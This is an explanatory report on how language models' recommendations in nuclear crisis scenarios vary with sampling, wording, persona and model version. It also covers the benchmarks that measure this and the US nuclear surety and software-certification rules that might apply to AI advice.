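# Prompt Sensitivity and Non-Reproducibility of Language Models' Strategic Judgments

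## How a language model gives strategic advice, and the ways its answer can change

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. After developers train it on an enormous collection of writing, it can answer questions, summarise documents and argue a case on many subjects, including nuclear strategy. Armed forces have adopted such programs for planning and intelligence work, and researchers have given them crisis scenarios to see what they recommend. The recommendations often change when it seems they should not, for instance when someone sends the same question twice. This matters most where nuclear weapons are involved, because the people responsible want to predict how each part of a system will behave and to be able to find out afterwards why it behaved as it did.

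An invented crisis will serve as the example:

> During a war fought so far with conventional weapons, a hostile state's missiles have struck a base where China stores nuclear warheads. The warheads survived. Satellite images suggest that a second strike will come within twelve hours. What should China do?

We call this the depot question. The model has to pick one of five options: do nothing that escalates, threaten conventional force, use conventional force, threaten nuclear force, or use nuclear force. These options follow *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a set of 151 expert-written scenarios from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI.

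### From prompt to recommendation

The prompt is all the text a model receives before it answers. An official might type only the depot question, but whoever built the tool has normally placed a system prompt before it, a set of standing instructions that the user may never see. The system prompt that Jensen and colleagues wrote begins "You are an advisor on nuclear decision-making" and requires a short piece of reasoning followed by exactly one option. Its opening words assign a persona, a role or character for the model to adopt.

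From the prompt, the model calculates a probability for every word that could come next. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are often fragments of words.) The software picks one, adds it to the text, and the model calculates again from the longer text. If $x$ is the prompt and $w_1,\dots,w_n$ are the words of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid x, w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}).$$

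Suppose the answer to the depot question so far reads "China should respond by", and the model gives "warning" a probability of 0.5, "dispersing" 0.3 and "striking" 0.1, with the rest spread over other words. The software usually draws the next word at random according to those probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one, and a setting called temperature controls how varied the draws are. If it draws "striking", every later word has to fit a text in which China strikes. Because the program has no stored verdict on bombed depots to look up, one unlikely draw near the start can lead to a different recommendation. Asking for the reasoning first does not remove the problem, because the choice then depends on which reasons were drawn.

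The probabilities come from the model's weights, the numbers set during training. A model version is one fixed set of weights, and a company can release a new version under the same product name. Jensen and colleagues recorded an identifier for each of the eight models they tested. The one for Claude Sonnet 4.5 contains a date, 20250929, so someone who wants to repeat the test next year can tell which version to request. The one for GPT-5.2 is simply "gpt-5.2", which doesn't show which version was tested.

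### Wargames and escalation ladders

Much of the research on language models in crises uses wargames. In a wargame, players act as governments or commanders, an umpire or a rulebook determines the results of their moves, and the next turn starts from there. Researchers have used language models as the players. The depot question is like a single turn of such a game. Consistency is far easier to measure with single questions because every run starts from the same situation, whereas in a full game one different move on the second turn can lead to a very different conflict by the fifth.

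To compare moves, analysts use an escalation ladder, which orders hostile acts from mild to catastrophic. The best known is the strategist Herman Kahn's, which has 44 rungs. Jensen and colleagues reduced these to their five options. Scholars disagree about the order of the rungs. Kahn placed conventional war below nuclear threats, but the scholars who compile the Militarized Interstate Dispute data, a record of threats and uses of force between states, rank even a nuclear alert below a conventional attack. Jensen and colleagues therefore rely on only three tiers: no escalation, conventional and nuclear. If the answer to the depot question changes from a conventional strike to a nuclear threat, it moves into the nuclear tier, but it is debatable whether the new answer is more dangerous.

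### Five changes to one question

If an evaluator sends the depot question again unchanged, any difference in the answer comes from the random draws or from the hardware and software that run the model. Published tests do not always repeat the prompt exactly. Jensen and colleagues gave every prompt to every model five times, but they shuffled the order of the options each time because models can favour certain positions in a list. That is a sensible precaution, though it means that differences between their repeats may also come from the new order.

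The evaluator can also reword the question. A paraphrase keeps the facts, the goal and the options the same. For example, one paraphrase says the missiles "have hit" the base instead of "have struck" it. Framing adds or alters text to change the emphasis, the pressure or the goals, but keeps the events the same. A typical framing sentence from the benchmark is "Some decision makers are advocating for using a strategic nuclear strike."

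Changing the persona or the acting state takes only a word or two. The persona is the role the model plays when it gives advice, and the system prompt might change it from an adviser to a missile-force commander or an arms-control negotiator. The acting state is the country whose decision the model has to recommend, and it changes if Pakistan replaces China throughout the prompt.

The evaluator can change the language by translating the whole prompt, or by leaving the question in English and telling the model to reason in another language, such as Japanese. To change the model, the evaluator sends the same prompt to another company's system or to a later version of the original one.

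### Repeatable, reproducible, robust

Suppose that fifty runs of the depot question all produce "threaten conventional force". The advice is repeatable, meaning that the same model gives the same recommendation whenever it receives the identical prompt. The evaluator then replaces "struck" with "hit" and gets "threaten nuclear force" in all fifty runs. The advice is still perfectly repeatable, but it is not robust, because robust advice stays the same when the prompt changes in ways that should not matter.

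Conversely, a model might recommend the conventional threat in about seven runs out of ten and the nuclear threat in the other three, and keep to those proportions however the evaluator words the question. The spread of answers is then robust, but an official who asks once still cannot know which answer they will get.

Advice is reproducible if another party can later get the same recommendation from the recorded model, prompt and settings. Even perfectly repeatable advice can fail to be reproducible. For example, an investigator who returns to the depot question after a year may find that the company has withdrawn the model version, or that nobody kept the system prompt. Advice that varies from run to run can in principle be reproduced if the record includes the seed (the number from which the software generates its random draws) and the computer carries out the arithmetic in the same way.

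Repeatability, robustness and reproducibility are not enough to make advice good. A model would have all three if it recommended a nuclear launch every time it was asked, in every wording and every year.

### When the answer ought to change

If the depot question also included the information that the missiles destroyed warheads and that a second wave is already in the air, an adviser should reconsider the recommendation. A change of answer for this kind of reason is justified, because someone can point to the difference in the prompt and explain why it matters to the decision. Nobody can give such an explanation for a switch between "hit" and "struck", so a change of answer there is arbitrary.

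The country swap is harder to judge. China has pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, while Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. An adviser who took both doctrines seriously could well answer the depot question differently for the two countries. Jensen and colleagues accept this and decline to call differences between countries a bias, since that would require a neutral reference point. Their design cannot show how much of a difference doctrine explains. Researchers could test this by writing the same doctrine into the prompt for both countries and checking whether a gap remains, although geography and arsenal size could still account for some of it.

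Framing can be hard to separate from evidence. The benchmark's experts accepted a framing sentence only if it left the event and the policy options unchanged, but one sentence they accepted states that analysts have judged the adversary's actions a critical threat to national survival. A human adviser might reasonably treat that as evidence. If a model's advice changes after such a sentence, that is therefore weaker proof that the advice is arbitrary than if it changes when only a verb is replaced.

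Translating a question exactly should not change the advice, but exact translation is sometimes impossible in this field. For example, the usual Chinese word for deterrence, *weishe*, also covers compelling an opponent to act. Different advice from the commander and negotiator personas is justified if the user wanted to hear two advocates, but hard to defend if the user wanted the model's best judgment and the role was incidental. Two models may also disagree as two competent experts do. Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers for comparison, reasoning that experts can disagree starkly and that a fair baseline would need a great many of them.

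Changes in a model's answer seem hardest to justify when the same prompt is repeated, because nothing in the prompt differs. They can still be defended when two options are nearly equal in merit, since a split among the answers then reflects doubt. That is a fair reading of fifty runs, but an official who asks once sees only a single recommendation with a tidy rationale and no sign of the split.

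### Where the advice could enter nuclear work

A model can influence a launch order indirectly. In the depot crisis, it might condense two hundred damage reports into a page, assess how likely the second strike is, or draft the list of options that a planner takes to the head of government. Each of these texts could come out differently on another run. If the summary leaves out that the warheads survived, the head of government will misunderstand what happened when deciding how to respond.

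Some related uses are already in development. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes Pentagon plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data, as well as machine-learning software to weed out false missile tracks. Not all of this involves language models. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judged in June that nuclear operations were "clearly taking a back seat" at the US Department of Defense to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. This is only partly reassuring, because a conventional war can turn into a nuclear crisis, as it does in the depot question, and the planning tools and intelligence summaries will already be in use by then.

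### The promise of human control

All nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The wording below comes from the Arms Control Association's fact sheet *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026.

| State | Statement | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
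| United States | Report to the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) review conference, May 2026 | A human "in the loop" in all cases, for "informing and executing" the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use |
| United Kingdom | Defence AI strategy, June 2022; joint paper with the US and France, August 2022 | Human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times, whatever use it makes of AI |
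| France | Joint paper of August 2022, cited again in its 2026 NPT report | Human control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| Russia | 2026 NPT report | Human involvement and judgment play "a decisive role" in the nuclear field |
| China | Joint statement with the US, November 2024; white paper, November 2025 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and over all relevant weapons systems |
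| India | Statement in Geneva, February 2026 | Decisions on nuclear weapons stay under human control |
| Pakistan | Reply to a UN resolution on military AI | Support for the principle, and a call for all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it |

The American, British and French formula matters for advice because it extends to actions critical to "informing" a decision, which could include a model's summary of the damage at the depot. The 2024 statement by China and the United States concerns only the decision itself, so a leader who read only machine-written assessments would still satisfy it. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* would narrow this gap by requiring, at a minimum, that leaders know when AI has generated an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions, and keep the authority and time to disregard it.

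No government has agreed to that minimum with another. The Arms Control Association found no shared definitions or guidelines for AI in nuclear operations. It repeated the complaint in September in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, adding that there are no accountability mechanisms. Russia has opposed terms such as "reliability" and "traceability" in international agreements on military AI, arguing that international law does not clearly define them. According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), governments have disavowed launch decisions by AI but have not formally committed to renouncing them. Most of the statements in the table are declarations of policy, though the United States has also put a version into law, in its defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025.

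Attempts to strengthen the principle have made little progress. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 on AI in nuclear command, control and communications. According to the Singapore institute RSIS (2026), it calls for human control and oversight of those systems and urges the nuclear-weapon states to publish national policies affirming this. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that those states all abstained or voted against it. The five nuclear-armed members of the NPT held talks on their doctrines in New York in October 2026, but none had published any outcome when the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) appeared the next month.

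On 19 November, Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin announced agreements on energy and nuclear risks after meeting in China, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026). A day later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. His remarks, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), concern major military operations in general and do not mention nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. At a UN conference on 4 December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control and explicitly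 warned about AI in command and early-warning systems. All nine nuclear-armed states had boycotted the conference, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

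## What the nuclear assurance standards require

An evaluator needs a standard to judge whether a model's advice is stable enough to use near nuclear decisions. The obvious candidates are the US rules for nuclear surety, the American term for the combined safety, security and control of nuclear weapons. The Department of Defense writes these rules for weapons in military custody, and the Department of Energy writes them for the laboratories and plants that design, build and dismantle weapons. The public rules cover weapons, control software and the people who handle them. They show what officials demand where a malfunction could set off a nuclear weapon, but they do not cover advice.

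### The four surety standards

The military rules rest on four short standards. The current wording comes from the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), an instruction dated 17 December 2024. It calls for positive measures to:

- prevent a weapon from producing a nuclear yield if it is in an accident or a crew jettisons it in an emergency;
- prevent anyone from deliberately pre-arming, arming, launching or releasing a weapon, except on emergency war orders or at the direction of competent authority;
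- prevent those same steps from happening inadvertently, in normal conditions and in credible abnormal ones such as a crash or a fire;
- prevent unauthorised access or actions, "by physical or digital means", that could lead to the loss of a weapon or to any of those steps without authority.

Deborah Rosenblum, a senior Department of Defense acquisition official, said in *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, a press release about the new instruction, that the standards had not substantively changed since their development in 1960. The main change is in the security standard. Its earlier wording, which appears in the Department of the Air Force's manual for weapon software, *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020), requires only "adequate security of nuclear weapons". The new wording covers people who reach a weapon system through its software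 or data as well as those who reach it physically. The instruction also brings cybersecurity, supply-chain risk and threats from "emerging and disruptive technology" into the surety programme.

These changes did not take effect immediately. Under the Department of Defense instruction, a modified standard applies only after the department publishes implementing documents and the armed services revise their own. Until then, the existing requirements stay in force.

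### Positive measures

A positive measure is a design feature, rule or procedure that actively prevents a nuclear accident or an unauthorised act, such as a lock on a switch or a rule that nobody may work on a weapon alone. The Department of Defense defines "prevent" here as minimising the possibility of an undesired event, and adds that it does not imply absolute assurance.

The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), an order approved on 5 August, gives the clearest account of how much prevention is enough. For every credible chain of events that could end in an unintended detonation during work on a weapon, it requires a positive measure that breaks the chain and a second, independent measure in case the first fails. Suppose a faulty electrical tester could send current into a weapon. A current limiter in the tester and a physical barrier in the circuit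 count as two measures only if either could stop the current alone. If they work only in combination, they count as one. Without the second measure, the work may go ahead only if safety is adequate by other means and the Under Secretary for Nuclear Security approves.

The order also ranks the measures. Eliminating the hazard comes first, followed by engineered features, preferably passive ones that need no power or action to work. Administrative measures, such as a rule requiring someone to check something, come last and are for cases where engineering cannot control the hazard.

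### Always and never

*Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's official handbook, says the aim of these standards is that a weapon should always work when the president has ordered its use and should never go off otherwise. These two requirements can conflict. Reliability is the probability that the weapon works as designed, while safety depends on how it behaves when something breaks. For example, an explosive that resists shock and heat makes accidents less dangerous, but it is heavier and bulkier than the ordinary kind, so designers cannot fit it into every weapon.

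Modern American weapons reconcile the two with components called stronglinks and weaklinks. A barrier keeps electrical energy away from the parts that cause a detonation. Energy can cross it only through the stronglinks, switches that let energy through when they receive one particular pattern of long and short pulses. Lightning or a short circuit is extremely unlikely to produce that pattern. One stronglink needs a pattern that a person must enter and that the weapon cannot store. Another typically lets energy through only when sensors detect the expected flight path. The weaklinks are parts that the weapon needs to detonate, and engineers design them to fail in a fire or crash before the stronglinks or the barrier fail.

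The handbook sets three numerical limits.

| Condition | What must not happen | Highest permitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| Normal environment, before the weapon receives its enabling and arming signals | Premature nuclear detonation | One in a billion per weapon lifetime |
| Accident or other abnormal environment, before the weapon receives its enabling signals | Premature nuclear detonation | One in a million per accident or exposure |
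| Something sets off the conventional explosive at one point | Nuclear yield above that of four pounds of TNT | One in a million per such event |

In its August order, the Department of Energy repeated these figures as its officials' negotiating positions on requirements for new or refurbished weapons. The first limit is per weapon, so for 4,000 weapons it allows a total probability of about four in a million over all their lifetimes. The second applies only once an accident has happened, so the yearly risk also depends on the number of accidents.

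Nobody could confirm such numbers by trial alone. If the true probability of a detonation per accident is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95 per cent confident that $p$ is below one in a million, a tester would need

$$(1-10^{-6})^n \le 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n \approx 3{,}000{,}000$$

staged accidents without a single detonation. Engineers have to argue from the design instead. If two safety devices each fail once in a thousand accidents, and their failures are truly independent, both fail together once in a million. One shared flaw would invalidate that calculation, which is why the rules insist so strongly on independence.

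Both limits on premature detonation apply only until the weapon receives its enabling signals. They do not limit how often a president sends those signals by mistake. A launch ordered because of an incorrect damage summary would not breach any of the three standards.

### Which software the Air Force criteria cover

The Department of the Air Force manual applies the surety standards to software that handles data used to target, pre-arm, arm, launch, release, authorise or monitor the use of a nuclear weapon, or to make one safe. It also covers certain test equipment, software written specially to control essential facilities, and programs that interface with any of these.

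The manual's central concept is the Critical Signal, a message or action that intentionally helps to ready a weapon for use or return it to a safe state. The signal starts with an authorised person's action, which the manual calls human intent, and travels through the system until the weapon responds. A converter that passes on an encrypted command it cannot read or usefully alter has no safety impact, but a program that can start or change the command, or block an order to make the weapon safe, is "nuclear critical software" and is subject to the strictest rules.

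The manual exempts aircraft mission-planning software from nuclear safety certification because an operator establishes human intent by entering the targeting data into the weapon system. The exemption therefore depends on that operator standing between the planning software and the weapon. A language model that advises on whether to strike at all would have even more people between it and the weapon.

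### How the software must behave

Covered software may send the final launch or release signal only after two distinct human affirmations that nobody could give by accident, but a single action must be enough to withdraw consent. The manual also warns against any design in which the weapon proceeds unless someone intervenes, such as one that pre-arms automatically if the operator fails to press a switch.

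The same asymmetry applies to failures. Under the manual, losing a launch signal is generally a reliability problem, because the weapon stays safe, while losing an operator's withdrawal of consent is a safety problem. The software must therefore put commands that make the weapon safe ahead of every other message, and must return to a known safe state when it detects a fault it cannot repair.

Other rules govern the bit patterns that represent commands. If a program represented "safe" as 0101 and "arm" as 0110, an error in the last two bits would turn one command into the other. The manual requires patterns different enough that flipping two bits never produces another valid command.

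Several rules concern repeatability and reproducibility directly:

- Written coding standards must require deterministic execution, meaning that the same inputs and starting state lead to the same steps.
- The program must use the same memory layout on every run and must not be able to modify its own instructions.
- Software that cancels a Critical Signal or makes a weapon safe may not use any algorithm with "random execution", which excludes a language model's random word draws from that role.
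- Developers should make software reproducible both when they compile it (translate it into machine instructions) and when it runs.

The last of these uses "should", whereas the others use "shall", which is binding. A programme office that cannot comply with a binding rule may apply for a deviation.

Evaluators examine the source code itself, so the manual calls for code that is intelligible and easy to audit, even when another program generated it. Developers may use commercial or open-source software only if they can obtain the source code and have reviewed it to the level certification requires, though the manual makes an allowance for certain established operating systems.

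### Independent analysis

The Air Force Safety Center's nuclear weapons safety branch decides which of three kinds of check a program needs.

| Check | Who carries it out | What it must establish | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis | Independent organisation | The software meets its safety requirements and does nothing else that could cause a violation, whether through error or sabotage | Software that starts, alters or validates a Critical Signal, or shares memory with software that can alter one |
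| Nuclear Safety Analysis and Technical Evaluation | Independent organisation | The software meets its nuclear safety requirements | Software that passes on targeting data or tests weapon components |
| Nuclear Safety Regression Testing | Usually the developer | An update has not disturbed Critical Signals or the commands that make a weapon safe | Updates to other software that could still have an indirect effect |

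The Department of the Air Force requires the two independent analyses to be managed, funded and carried out separately from development. The analysts may not belong to the same company as the developers. The development team must wait three years, or the length of the latest release cycle if that is longer, before taking on a former analyst. Analysts sign nondisclosure agreements and keep their test methods from the developers, who could otherwise write software to pass the tests.

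The analysts also acquire their own tools. At the end, they should rebuild the program from its source code and compare the result, bit for bit, with what the developer delivered. This is a very strict form of reproducibility, because a second organisation has to produce an identical file. The demand for consistent compilation matters here because a harmless difference between two builds would be hard to tell from tampering.

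Final tests must run on the hardware that crews will use, or on something demonstrably equivalent. According to the manual, inspection and analysis can generally show compliance, but running the software is more likely to reveal anomalous behaviour, particularly in complex systems.

### When a change forces recertification

Only a certified configuration may go into operational use. The developer must keep code, tools and test procedures in a secure record system whose entries nobody can forge or disown. After any change to nuclear critical software, the programme office must go through the certification process again. If the change requires a cross-check analysis, the analysts must examine the changed lines and every component that interfaces with the modified software.

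A change can count even if nobody edits the program. If a component would normally need an analysis of the effects of a change, moving it to a different processor or rebuilding it with changed development tools requires a new one. If an update elsewhere only requires critical software to be rebuilt, the developer runs regression tests and should show that the critical part is identical to the certified version. Small changes to uncertified components can add up over several releases until the safety branch orders further checks.

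The manual therefore forbids continuous delivery, the now common practice of releasing frequent updates after automated tests, for nuclear critical software. Other software in the same weapon system may receive such updates, but only if a barrier separates it from the critical software. The critical software may send out status data over a one-way link, but it may not process anything from the frequently updated software. For example, it could send status data to a chatbot whose supplier updated it every few weeks, but it could not take input from the chatbot.

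Change control also applies to some non-specialised equipment. A companion Department of the Air Force manual treats this equipment as already certified in its original condition, but the safety branch must approve modifications that could affect the equipment's software or positive control features.

### A rewrite without a published result

The Air Force has been revising these criteria. In *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria*, Segura describes a three-day meeting at which more than 80 weapons safety experts from the service, industry and other parts of government worked on a new version, aiming to strengthen the criteria and give weapon programmes more flexibility. A photograph published with the Air Force Safety Center's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025) dates the meeting to June 2025. According to its caption,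 the new version was expected to be published later that year.

That target seems to have slipped. In July 2026 the Air Force's publications site still supplied the 2020 edition with its 2022 amendments. Neither that edition nor Segura mentions machine learning, though Segura refers to keeping up with "emerging technology" and cyber requirements, so it is unclear whether the new manual will address it. The existing definition of software covers data files that affect what a weapon does, so a model's weights would not be exempt just because nobody wrote them line by line.

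### Pairing and screening people

People behave differently from one occasion to the next, and the surety rules allow for this. They control human error and malice by requiring that people be selected carefully, work in pairs, and be removed if they become unreliable.

Under the two-person rule, at least two people must be present whenever anyone has authorised access to a nuclear weapon. According to the Department of Defense handbook, each must hold a clearance and reliability certification, know the task, and be able to detect when something is done incorrectly. The Department of Defense instruction also says that people with access to a category of secrets about how someone might bypass a weapon's protections may not serve on a two-person team that could give access to a weapon. Their knowledge of the weak points would make them harder for a partner to catch.

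Before certification, a candidate goes through a security investigation and a medical evaluation. Officials check the candidate's file and professional qualifications, and hold an interview where the candidate can disclose problems. A certifying official then makes an overall judgment. Evaluation continues for as long as the person does the job, and anyone who no longer meets the standard loses their nuclear duties.

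The screening applies to people who have access to weapons or who handle weapons, weapon systems or nuclear materials. Advising a president on whether to use nuclear weapons does not by itself put someone in that group. The public rules also do not require a human adviser to give the same answer when asked the same question twice.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

A fault can mislead decision-makers without affecting any weapon. On 9 November 1979, warning displays at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a test scenario had entered the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, which showed no attack.

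On 3 June 1980, displays at US command posts again showed incoming missiles, this time in numbers that kept changing, and bomber crews started their engines. The false warning returned three days later. Engineers traced it to a faulty computer chip in a communications device that regularly sent test messages. These messages should have reported zero attacking missiles, but the chip had replaced the zero with other digits.

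NORAD is commonly said to have found the chip by leaving the equipment in the same configuration after the first alarm until the fault recurred. If so, this shows why reproducibility matters to investigators. An intermittent fault may leave no visible damage, and replacing parts or reloading software can make it disappear without anyone learning the cause. Explaining the 1979 alarm required a different kind of record, one that showed where the data on the screens had come from.

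In both cases, people could check the warning against other sensors. Mistaken strategic advice may be harder to catch, because no sensor can show whether a recommendation is wrong.

### What is secret, and what the rules leave out

Some of the rules are classified. The Department of Defense instruction lists several classified companion documents, including a directive on nuclear command and control, an instruction on controlling the use of nuclear weapons, and minimum standards for securing command communications. The Department of Energy order has a classified attachment on how long protective devices must delay someone trying to use a weapon without authority. An outsider can therefore read in detail how weapon software must handle a launch signal, but can learn much less about the systems through which a president receives information and gives orders. Classified rules may well exist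 for software that supports a president's decisions.

The public rules do not govern advice. The standard against deliberate launch makes an exception for the direction of competent authority, and the instruction names the president as the sole authority for using US nuclear weapons. The instruction does not cover whether the president had good reasons. It does require certification of software before "nuclear operations", and it defines certification as a finding that the software and the people using it can safely perform nuclear weapon functions and missions. Drafting a list of options for a head of government is not obviously one of those functions or missions.

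### What Congress has put into law

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the annual law in which the U.S. Congress sets defence policy. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It names three ways AI could do so: by compromising the functioning of weapon systems, by compromising the checks that confirm a message comes from the command authorities, or by weakening the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human actions.

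This is narrower than the American diplomatic commitment to keep a human "in the loop" for both "informing and executing" such decisions, because the law protects only human action taken after the president has decided. In the same section, Congress also sees opportunities for AI in early-warning networks, strategic communications and more efficient planning, provided that the tools do not make critical strategic assets easier to compromise. The section sets no test of consistency and no penalty.

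The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 act contains a stricter rule, which would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft omits a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. For military AI more generally, it would require systems to record the data and logic behind target selection, and would set up a repository of failures and near misses.

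The committee finished its draft in June. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) was still a bill in the text dated 8 December. The Senate wording would also leave it unclear whether a president could consult a model about a launch. The ban on using AI "for" a launch decision could cover only letting AI decide, or it could extend to a model's recommendation.

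## Setting up a test of consistency and measuring disagreement

The public surety rules contain no test for advice, so an evaluator who wants to measure how stable a model's recommendations are has to design one. The evaluator must choose a crisis, the form the answers may take, how often to repeat each prompt, and how to turn the answers into a number. Two careful evaluators can make these choices differently and disagree about which model is more consistent.

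### Choosing the scenario

Full wargames are poorly suited to such a test because the runs soon diverge. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had models lead opposing states through a nuclear crisis over many turns. On each turn, a model signaled its intentions and then chose an action, which could differ from the signal. It also had to write a "consistency statement" explaining how the action fitted its forecast of the opponent's next move. These statements may show whether the reasoning within one turn is coherent, but they don't measure repeatability, since a model could write equally good justifications for a nuclear threat in one run and a withdrawal in the next.

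An evaluator can keep some of the story and still fix the starting point by writing the earlier turns in advance. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, wrote nine rounds of an escalating contest between two fictional countries and let the model choose only the tenth move, on a scale from 0 (pass) to 10 (nuclear launch). Because the history never varies, earlier choices cannot explain differences in the last move. Several models refuse to answer when asked directly whether to launch, and the story also gets around this. But it greatly simplifies the decision, because only the model's side has nuclear weapons and a launch eliminates the opponent and ends the game, so there is no risk of retaliation.

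The evaluator must also decide whether to use one crisis or many. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) bases most of its tests on a single confrontation in the Taiwan Strait, in which Chinese militia vessels harass a damaged American destroyer. Using one crisis makes it easier to collect many answers to the same question. But if the options in that crisis are closely matched, the model will look less stable than it would on most questions.

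### Free text or fixed options

Shrivastava and colleagues asked for a short paragraph of recommendations, which is roughly what a human adviser would write. Jensen and colleagues had the model pick from a list, as in the depot question. Software can compare two picks instantly and without dispute. Two paragraphs are much harder to compare, because they may recommend the same thing in different words or differ in a single important clause.

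The answer format can change which model looks unreliable. Shrivastava and colleagues gave the same Taiwan crisis to five models a second time and asked them to rank nineteen actions, from a high-level visit to a full nuclear attack. GPT-4 had been the least consistent of the five when it wrote paragraphs, but it was among the most consistent when it ranked actions, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was the least. A defence ministry that chose a model using a multiple-choice test could therefore be misled about how consistent the model would be when writing memos.

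### Scoring free-text answers

To compare paragraphs, Shrivastava and colleagues used BERTScore, a measure of how similar two texts are in meaning. BERTScore converts each token in both texts into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the token and the words around it. Tokens used in similar ways get vectors that point in similar directions, so the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar the tokens are. BERTScore matches each token in each text with the most similar token in the other, then combines the similarities into one number. After rescaling, identical texts score 1 and unrelated texts score about 0.

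The inconsistency score is one minus this similarity. Shrivastava and colleagues sent the same prompt 20 times, which gives $20 \times 19 / 2 = 190$ pairs of answers, and averaged over all of them:

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{1}{190}\sum_{i<j}\bigl(1 - B(a_i,a_j)\bigr),$$

where $B(a_i,a_j)$ is the rescaled similarity of answers $i$ and $j$. They repeated the whole procedure 20 times for each model.

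A score such as 0.4 is hard to interpret without knowing what kinds of differences produce it, so Shrivastava and colleagues had a model answer general-knowledge questions and then alter its answers in controlled ways. Replacing words with synonyms gave a mean score of 0.08, and reordering clauses or sentences gave 0.17. Changing the meaning while keeping the form as close as possible gave 0.37. They took a score of 0.25 or more as a sign of at least some difference in meaning.

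That threshold is reasonable for the texts they checked, but it's less secure for military advice. Each altered answer was an edited copy of its original, whereas two fresh answers to a wargame differ in wording, order and incidental detail all at once. Their scores will tend to be higher for that reason alone. Three pairs that Shrivastava and colleagues published show how the score relates to the decision:

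| Score | One answer | The other answer | Does the decision change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Express regret, propose talks, keep forces in place | The same three steps, with orders to avoid further engagements unless directly threatened | Barely |
| 0.39 | Open direct talks, seek a diplomatic solution, reinforce the rules for self-defence | Ask for a ceasefire and negotiations, keep personnel safe | Barely |
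| 0.72 | Send more ships to ensure overwhelming force | Move the task force further away | Yes |

The pair that scores 0.39 is well above the threshold and above the average for a deliberate change of meaning, but a president would do much the same thing after receiving either answer. Conversely, "China should threaten a nuclear response" and "China should not threaten a nuclear response" would probably score low because they share almost all their words. The inconsistency score is useful for comparing models or settings on similar texts, but an evaluator has to read the answers to tell whether the decision changed.

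Shrivastava and colleagues also tried a stricter method that put two answers in the same group only if each logically implied the other. It failed because the answers were paragraphs, and nearly every one contained some detail that the others lacked. Most answers therefore ended up in their own group, which made every model look almost completely inconsistent. Relaxing the rule so that only one answer had to imply the other, without contradiction, did not help.

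### The fixed-option benchmark

The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark avoids the problem of comparing texts and covers far more situations. Of its 151 scenarios, 76 concern escalation. The other 75 are split equally among arms control, non-proliferation (how strongly to act against another state's nuclear programme) and proliferation (whether to build nuclear weapons). Two specialists with PhDs in international relations drew the scenarios from scholarship and crisis data, and removed details that tied them to particular historical cases. Other experts reviewed each scenario, and military officers checked a subset.

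The scenarios leave the states unnamed, so Jensen and colleagues could insert different countries into the same crisis. Each escalation prompt also has three versions: one with no framing, one that mentions a threat to the state's survival and a strategic nuclear strike, and one that mentions the same threat and a tactical strike. These combinations give 9,514 prompts. Each of the eight models answered every prompt five times at a temperature of 1, for a total of 380,560 responses.

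Because the order of the options changed on every run, Jensen and colleagues could check whether models favoured certain positions. In the escalation scenarios, which had five options, each position would have received 20 per cent of the answers if position made no difference, but the shares ranged from 16.5 to 22.7 per cent. The effect was much larger in arms control, which had only two options. Llama 4 Maverick chose whichever option came second in 65 per cent of its answers there.

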